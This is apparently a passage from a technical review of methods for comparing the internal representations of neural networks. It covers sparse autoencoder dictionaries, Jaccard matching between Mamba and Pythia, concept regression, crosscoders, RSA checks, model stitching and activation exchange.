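The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues write its training objective for an activation vector x as

minimise ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), where z = ReLU(xW).

The matrix W turns the activations into a code z, which has one number for each entry in the dictionary. Each row of D is an entry, a vector of length 1 in activation space. The reconstruction zD is a weighted sum of these entries. The penalty R(z) grows with the number or strength of the active entries, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Because the dictionary has more entries than the layer has units, many codes could reproduce the same activations, and the penalty selects a sparse one.

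The objective contains no labels, so people name an entry afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The entries can differ from the features a network was built from. Network A has one unit for colour and one for shape, and represents a blue square as (2, 1). A dictionary with one entry per unit uses two active entries for this stimulus, with strengths 2 and 1. With a third entry in the direction of (2, 1), the dictionary can represent the stimulus using that entry alone, with strength √5, or about 2.24. Both codes reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second is sparser, so the penalty favours an entry for blue squares over separate entries for blue and square.

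### Matching entries by when they are active

Once each network has a dictionary, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and look for pairs of entries that respond alike. They can correlate the strengths of two entries across inputs, or ignore strength and measure how often the entries are active together. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity,

J = (inputs that activate both entries) / (inputs that activate at least one).

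Whether a J value is high depends on how often the entries are active. Two unrelated entries that are each active on a share p of the inputs have an expected J of about p/(2 − p). This is 0.005 if each is active on 1% of the inputs, but 0.33 if each is active on half of them. Choosing the best partner from thousands of candidates raises the chance level further.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, used this measure to compare two small language models. Pythia-70m is a transformer, which can look back at every earlier word. Mamba-130m is a state-space model, which compresses the earlier text into a hidden state of fixed size. The researchers ran both on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia and took activations from the middle of each model. For each of the 12,288 entries in Mamba's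 dictionary, they found the entry in Pythia's dictionary of 32,768 with the highest Jaccard similarity.

They counted a match above 0.35 as strong, and 12,285 of the Mamba entries (99.98%) had one. They take this as preliminary support for the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar data converge on the same features.

The percentage is much less informative than it looks. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing that the best matches ranged only from 0.234 to 0.411. If two entries are active equally often, a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 means that each is active on only about 52% of the tokens that activate the other, and even the study's best match, at 0.411, corresponds to 58%. A single Pythia entry active on every token would have a similarity with each Mamba entry equal to the share of tokens that activate the Mamba entry, so a few entries that are almost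 always active could even produce the narrow range. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no null distribution and that Pythia's larger dictionary may have inflated the matches.

One of the researchers' examples shows that their cut-off for strong similarity does little to separate matching entries from different ones. A Mamba entry responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and fragments of capitalised Spanish, while its closest Pythia entry responded only to the line break after a time in a table. The researchers present this pair as a clear difference between the models, yet its similarity was 0.324, just below the cut-off.

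The study produces a short list of specific differences to investigate, which no geometric score could provide. One Mamba entry, for example, responded to the "External links" headings near the end of Wikipedia articles. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that a model with a fixed-size memory needs such landmarks to keep track of its position in a document. They also propose, as a hypothesis, that Mamba combines unrelated formatting in single entries. This caution is appropriate because the observation is based on one pair. The broader claim of agreement has some independent support from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, cited in the study, which used correlations and found broad alignment between Mamba and Pythia.

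### Predicting one network's concepts from another's activations

Pairing entries one to one fails if one network represents something with a single entry and the other spreads it over several. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) avoid this in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* by testing whether a regression can predict a concept in one vision network from all the activations of the other.

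The method works on one class of images at a time. It cuts the images into patches, records the first network's activations A₁, and factorises them as A₁ ≈ U₁W₁. Each of the ten rows of W₁ is a concept, and the matching column of U₁ gives that concept's strength in each patch. The factorisation has the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder but uses a different algorithm. A sparse linear regression then predicts U₁ from the second network's activations. Each concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths. As a ceiling, the method also predicts each concept from the activations of the network it came from.

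To check the method, they planted a feature, much as Dujmović and colleagues did with pixels. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on photographs of birds, some with a 20 × 20 pixel pink square at a random position. In one network's training images, the square appeared on 70% of the images of common eiders, a species of duck, and so helped to identify them. In the other's, it appeared on half the images of every class and so did not help to identify any class. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy on test images in which every common eider had a square.

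The first network had developed a concept for the pink square, but the second network's activations did not predict it well, with a similarity of about zero. Two other concepts had high similarities. The method therefore identified the pink square as a difference between the networks, whereas a single score would have combined it with everything they had in common.

It could do this partly because the images were cut into patches. Every test image of a common eider contained the square, but only some patches of each image did, so the square and the bird varied separately. Cutting up the images had the same effect as adding blue circles and red squares to the confounded set. With whole images, the regression would have had no examples of common eiders without the square to learn from.

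For pairs of networks trained on ImageNet or bird images, most concepts had similarities above 0.6, but some important concepts in one network had no good counterpart in the other. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell, and the best prediction of it from a small vision transformer was too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people near gym equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues looked at these errors as well as the images with the strongest response, because two dissimilar concepts can share their top images and differ on the rest.

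They also tested whether such differences matter to the network's decisions. They replaced the strengths of one concept with those predicted from the other network, rebuilt the activations, and ran the classifier on them. For comparison, they did the same with strengths predicted from the network's own activations. Replacing a poorly predicted concept changed the classifier's output more, but only if the concept was important to its decisions. At least some of the low similarities therefore involve concepts the network uses. The experiment does not test whether the second network uses the concepts it shares with the first, because the intervention changes only the first network's activations.

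The regression also ignores how strongly the second network encodes a concept, so networks A and C would match perfectly. This is an advantage over RSA for listing shared features. The list is still approximate, because ten concepts per class don't fully explain the activations, and the size of the unexplained part varied between networks.

### Training one dictionary for several networks

Researchers can train the networks' dictionaries together instead of extracting features separately and matching them later. A crosscoder encodes each network's activations with a separate encoder, adds the resulting codes into one shared code, and reconstructs every network's activations from it. In a universal SAE, the code computed from one network must also reconstruct the activations of the others.

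*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals of these methods, translation and concept consistency. Suppose the same image produces activations x₁ and x₂ in two networks. Translation succeeds if the second network's decoder can turn the first network's code for x₁ into x₂. Concept consistency holds if the two encoders produce the same code, so that each entry is active for the same images in both networks.

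Each property would imply the other if every set of activations had only one possible code and the dictionaries reconstructed perfectly. But an overcomplete dictionary allows several codes for the same activations. For the blue square, one encoder might activate the entries for blue and square while the other activates the entry for blue squares. Both codes decode to the same activations, so translation is perfect even though the encoders use different concepts.

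To see how often this matters, Dhimoila and colleagues trained dictionaries for three vision networks (a supervised transformer, DINOv2 and SigLIP) with different combinations of objectives. They measured both properties with a set of tests on which higher scores are better. Some of these tests check whether a probe or intervention built from one network's concepts still works in another.

| Method | Translation | Concept consistency |
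|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Reconstruction and translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Reconstruction and consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| All three | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Universal SAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, shared code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |

Training for one property did little to improve the other. The zero for reconstruction alone should not count as evidence that the networks share no concepts, because separately trained dictionaries list their entries in an arbitrary order. More troubling, the last two rows show that the crosscoder's concepts appeared highly consistent only because it added the codes together. When the researchers tested each encoder separately, the consistency disappeared.

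Their own method uses all the objectives but needs both networks' activations for only one image in 100. For the rest, it matches the overall distributions of codes and activations. It scored 0.732 and 0.795. In a test with people, participants saw the images that most activate an entry in one network and two candidate sets from another. Their odds of choosing the intended match were 2.75 times as high as with unaligned dictionaries.

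Because a geometric score involves no concepts, it cannot distinguish translation from concept consistency. The study shows that even methods with concepts can confuse the two, so a claim that networks "share features" needs to specify the property measured. Agreement between dictionaries is also weaker evidence of shared features when the dictionaries were trained to agree. High consistency shows that a common vocabulary for the networks exists, not that each network would have produced it by itself. Dhimoila and colleagues note that their framework focuses on shared structure and does not explicitly model features specific to one network.

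### When disentangling raises the measured similarity

If superposition lowers the similarity scores of networks that share all their features, replacing the units with dictionary entries that separate the features should raise the scores. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested this in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* using soft matching, which pairs individual units.

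Soft matching should give a lower score when one network mixes features that the other represents in separate units. Suppose one network has a unit for each of several uncorrelated features, and a unit in the other network mixes n of them equally. The mixed unit's correlation with any single-feature unit is then at most 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features.

Longon and colleagues first trained pairs of small autoencoders to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks trained from different random seeds mixed the features differently, and almost no unit had a counterpart in the other network with a matching score above 0.5. Replacing the units with sparse autoencoder entries sharply raised the similarity between networks with 16 or 32 units, and with 32 it came close to the correct value of 1. With 8 units the similarity fell, possibly because the two networks had room for few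 features and had stored different ones.

They then compared pairs of ResNet-50s and pairs of vision transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Similarity rose in both transformer layers they tested and in the deeper ResNet layer, but fell in the intermediate ResNet layer. They suggest that intermediate layers contain simpler features with less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. They used entries from untrained autoencoders to control for the larger number of dimensions and their sparsity.

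Linear regression gave mixed results. Predicting one network's units from the other's dictionary entries generally worked better than predicting units from units. Predicting entries from entries usually worked worse, which Longon and colleagues attribute to accumulated reconstruction errors. They did not test RSA. They also could not verify what features the ImageNet networks contain, so the autoencoders may have created some of the similarity by building new representations. Still, the results from the small autoencoders, where the features were known, make it plausible that two networks can share features even when their unit-matching score is low.

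### Unstable dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders can make two networks' features look different when they are the same. Longon and colleagues list inconsistent features among the method's known problems, citing Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If two dictionaries for the same network share only some of their entries, two dictionaries for different networks will probably share no more, even if the networks have identical features. Researchers who report 60% shared features therefore need to measure what percentage of entries two dictionaries for a single network share. If that figure is also 60%, they have found no difference between the networks.

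Bhalla and colleagues reply that a dictionary's description can be stable even if its entries are not. Many concepts vary continuously, and language models represent their values along curves, such as a circle for the days of the week. A dictionary can cover a curve with entries that each respond to one stretch of it, and the curve can be divided in many equally good ways.

Suppose a model places the twelve months at equal distances around a circle. One dictionary has entries for January to April, May to August and September to December. Another has entries for March to June, July to October and November to February. Each entry shares two of its four months with its best match, so their Jaccard similarity is only 2/6, or 0.33. Yet the two dictionaries divide the circle equally well, since rotating it by two months turns one into the other. The choice of dictionary does not change the distances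 between months in the model.

The argument supports using geometry alongside feature matching, because any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well must also preserve their geometry. It explains how instability could arise, but not how much of the instability in real dictionaries comes from curves. Bhalla and colleagues also find that real autoencoders divide curves less neatly than this, with redundant entries and entries that respond to several things. They propose searching for groups of entries that together describe a curve. Matching these groups would be more stable, but it would compare small pieces of geometry, and someone would still have to decide which entries belong together.

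The set of entries active at one time is also unstable, in a different way. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) recorded the active entries for a noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and then added up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's entries. The result was similar across language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If entries worked like a list of properties, the entries for shovel would have stayed active and some for yellow would have joined them.

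Some of the lost entries had not disappeared from the model. In the middle layers, about 60% of them had been active at an earlier layer, and most of these had fallen just below the activation threshold. Bolik and colleagues doubt that the main cause is more specific entries replacing general ones, as with the entry for blue squares, because autoencoders designed to prevent this lost entries in much the same way. They also think interference between overlapping directions is not enough to explain the size of the effect. It may still be that the model represents a yellow shovel differently from a shovel.

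This instability is less serious for comparing networks, because both networks receive the same sentence. Two matched entries could both switch off when the adjective appears, and the match would hold. But if the entries respond differently to context, a match found with bare nouns may fail in ordinary text. Researchers can test for this by matching entries on one set of texts and measuring their agreement on another.

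### Using RSA to check a list of shared features

A list of matched features usually comes with the share of the dictionary that was matched, such as 80%. This share does not measure how much of the similarity between the networks the matches explain, since many matched entries may contribute almost nothing to the distances that RSA compares. To measure this with RSA, a researcher can split each network's activations into the part reconstructed from matched entries and the remainder, which includes unmatched entries and whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The researcher then computes RSA scores between the networks for the full activations, the matched parts and the remainders.

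The table illustrates the possible results with invented networks. In the first two rows, both networks encode colour with weight 2 and shape with weight 1, and each also has a private feature with weight 2, texture in one and position in the other. The third row compares networks A and C. The first three rows use a large stimulus set in which all the features vary independently. The last row uses the set of red circles and blue squares.

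| Case | Full activations | Matched part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape matched | 0.52 | 1 | 0 |
| Only shape matched, colour overlooked | 0.52 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A and C, both features matched | 0.47 | 0.47 | none |
| Colour-only and shape-only networks, confounded stimuli | 1 | 1 | none |

In the first case, the matched features account for all the agreement. In the second, the matched part still scores 1, but shape contributes only a ninth of each network's variance. The remainders score 0.50, so the networks share something the dictionaries missed. In the third, all the features match but the score is modest, so the networks have the same features at different strengths. Without the feature list, a researcher could not tell this case from the first.

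The matched score needs a control, because any large selection of entries might reproduce much of the geometry. The control has to draw the same number of entries at random from each full dictionary, ideally with similar frequency and variance. Shuffling partners within the matched set would not change the score, because the distances depend on which entries the researcher keeps in each network, not on how they are paired. In the first case, there are nine ways to choose two features from each network, and their average score is 0.34. The correct choice scores 1, so the matches explain far more than a random selection would.

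The three scores do not add up in any simple way, because the matched part and the remainder usually overlap in direction in a real dictionary. The full squared distances then contain a cross term as well as the squared distances from each part. It therefore makes sense to report each part's variance along with its score.

No version of this check helps with the last case, because any activity-based method would match one network's colour entry with the other's shape entry. A related problem is that two matched features may play different roles in their networks, and intervening on the networks can address this.

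### Model stitching

The oldest of these interventions connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. The researcher runs an input through the first network up to a chosen layer, transforms the activations h₁ with a simple trainable map T, and passes T(h₁) to the remaining layers of the second network. Training changes only T. If the combined network performs well, the first network's activations contain the information that the second network's later layers need, in a form that a simple map can convert.

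Stitching and RSA often disagree because T can change the strength of each feature. When T can be any linear map, networks A and C stitch perfectly despite their low RSA score, so good stitching does not require similar geometry. However, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the similarity of two networks' tables of inner products can bound the error after stitching, so networks with similar geometry are likely to stitch well.

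Successful stitching does not require similar information either. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together classifiers that relied on very different cues. They also stitched networks trained on other tasks and other types of data into networks trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet. Even clustered random noise worked. The later layers of a classifier need activations that lead to the right class, and a map that sends each cluster to the right region can provide them, whatever produced the clusters. The pixel network of Dujmović and colleagues would presumably stitch well to a normal network for the same reason, as long as the images contained the pixel.

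*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) responds that the standard form of the test is at fault because it doesn't account for what each network ignores. A network that relies on a pixel ignores the dog, while a normal network ignores the pixel. The training objective for T also matters. Training T to produce correct labels, or the second network's outputs, can be too forgiving because T can exploit quirks of the later layers. Training it to reproduce the second network's activations at the point of connection can be too strict because it penalises errors in directions that the later layers don't use. As a compromise, the paper proposes training T so that the combined network imitates the second network's activations at every layer from the connection to the penultimate one.

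Results from large vision models confirm that the objective matters. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), matching the final features gave better accuracy than matching the activations at the connection in every configuration of DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Connecting DINOv2 to SigLIP2 also worked better than the reverse, and one combined model outperformed both of its parents. Accuracy after stitching evidently measures something besides similarity, since no network can be more similar to a second network than the second is to itself. Stitching from a network with random weights is a useful control because it shows how much the map and the later layers can achieve without learned features from the first network.

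### Exchanging part of the activations

Stitching replaces everything the second network has at the chosen layer. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only the part that affects behaviour, and requires the exchange to work in both directions. The method learns a rotation (with a scale factor) for each network, Q₁ and Q₂, that collects the relevant information in the first few dimensions. For two networks of equal width, with activations h₁ and h₂ from different inputs, the new activations for the first network are

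h₁′ = Q₁⁻¹ [ (I − M) Q₁h₁ + M Q₂h₂ ],

where M is a diagonal matrix with ones for the exchanged dimensions and zeros for the rest. In words, the method rotates both sets of activations, copies the chosen dimensions from the second network into the first, and rotates back.

In Grant's main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 object symbols and must then produce the same number of response symbols. If the first network has read nine objects and the second five, the first should produce five responses after a successful exchange. Grant measures how often exchanges succeed on new sequences and reports the result for the direction with the lower success rate. Training also includes exchanges within each network, which encourage the rotation to separate relevant information from the rest.

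Grant compared the results with RSA and CKA scores for recurrent networks and small transformers that all performed the task almost perfectly. Two recurrent networks trained from different seeds exchanged information successfully in both their input embeddings and their hidden states, but RSA gave the embeddings a low similarity score. This disagreement is weak evidence about RSA in general, because the low score came from using Spearman correlation and rose almost to its ceiling with Pearson correlation.

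RSA and CKA suggested some similarity between the hidden states of recurrent networks and transformers, but exchanges between them mostly failed. Earlier work explains the failure. A recurrent network stores the running count in its hidden state and relies on it at the next step, whereas these transformers recompute the count from the input sequence each time, so changing the count in a transformer's hidden state has little lasting effect. Both kinds of network may encode the number of objects, and their geometries may partly agree for that reason, but they use the number differently, and a table of distances between hidden states does not show this.

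Stitching was again the easiest test to pass. Between two recurrent networks, Grant's method needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour, but stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2. Grant gives two reasons. The map can draw on information that the first network encodes but does not use. Stitching also replaces all of the second network's activations, so the map needs to produce only one adequate pattern for each behaviour and does not have to reproduce the normal variation in those activations.

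Researchers can also restrict the exchange to one variable. Recurrent networks trained to reproduce the count, to round it to a multiple of three, or to give its remainder after division by four each represented number along one or a few directions. But exchanging the number between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than exchanging it within one network, so the tasks had led to different encodings. Here the researcher must name the variable in advance, as in the regressions on feature RDMs.

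Most of these networks are very small, but one test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Grant fine-tuned copies of it to be toxic or harmless, and exchanges worked better between two toxic copies than between a toxic copy and a harmless one. For the harmless copies, however, results did not differ significantly between harmless and toxic partners. Grant acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee that an exchange leaves out irrelevant activity.

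Comparisons with brains pose a further difficulty, because researchers can record from neurons but usually cannot set their activations. Grant's workaround uses earlier recordings that correspond to the desired behaviour as targets for the exchanged activations. In a simulation where an artificial network stood in for the brain, this worked better than stitching in the direction that the researchers could not train by behaviour.

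A successful exchange shows that information from one network can serve the same function in the other from that layer onwards, but not that both networks obtained it from the same properties of the input. Two classifiers might have interchangeable representations of "dog" even though one relied on the dog's shape and the other on a pixel. To detect that difference, a researcher also has to change the input, as Dujmović and colleagues did when they removed the pixel.
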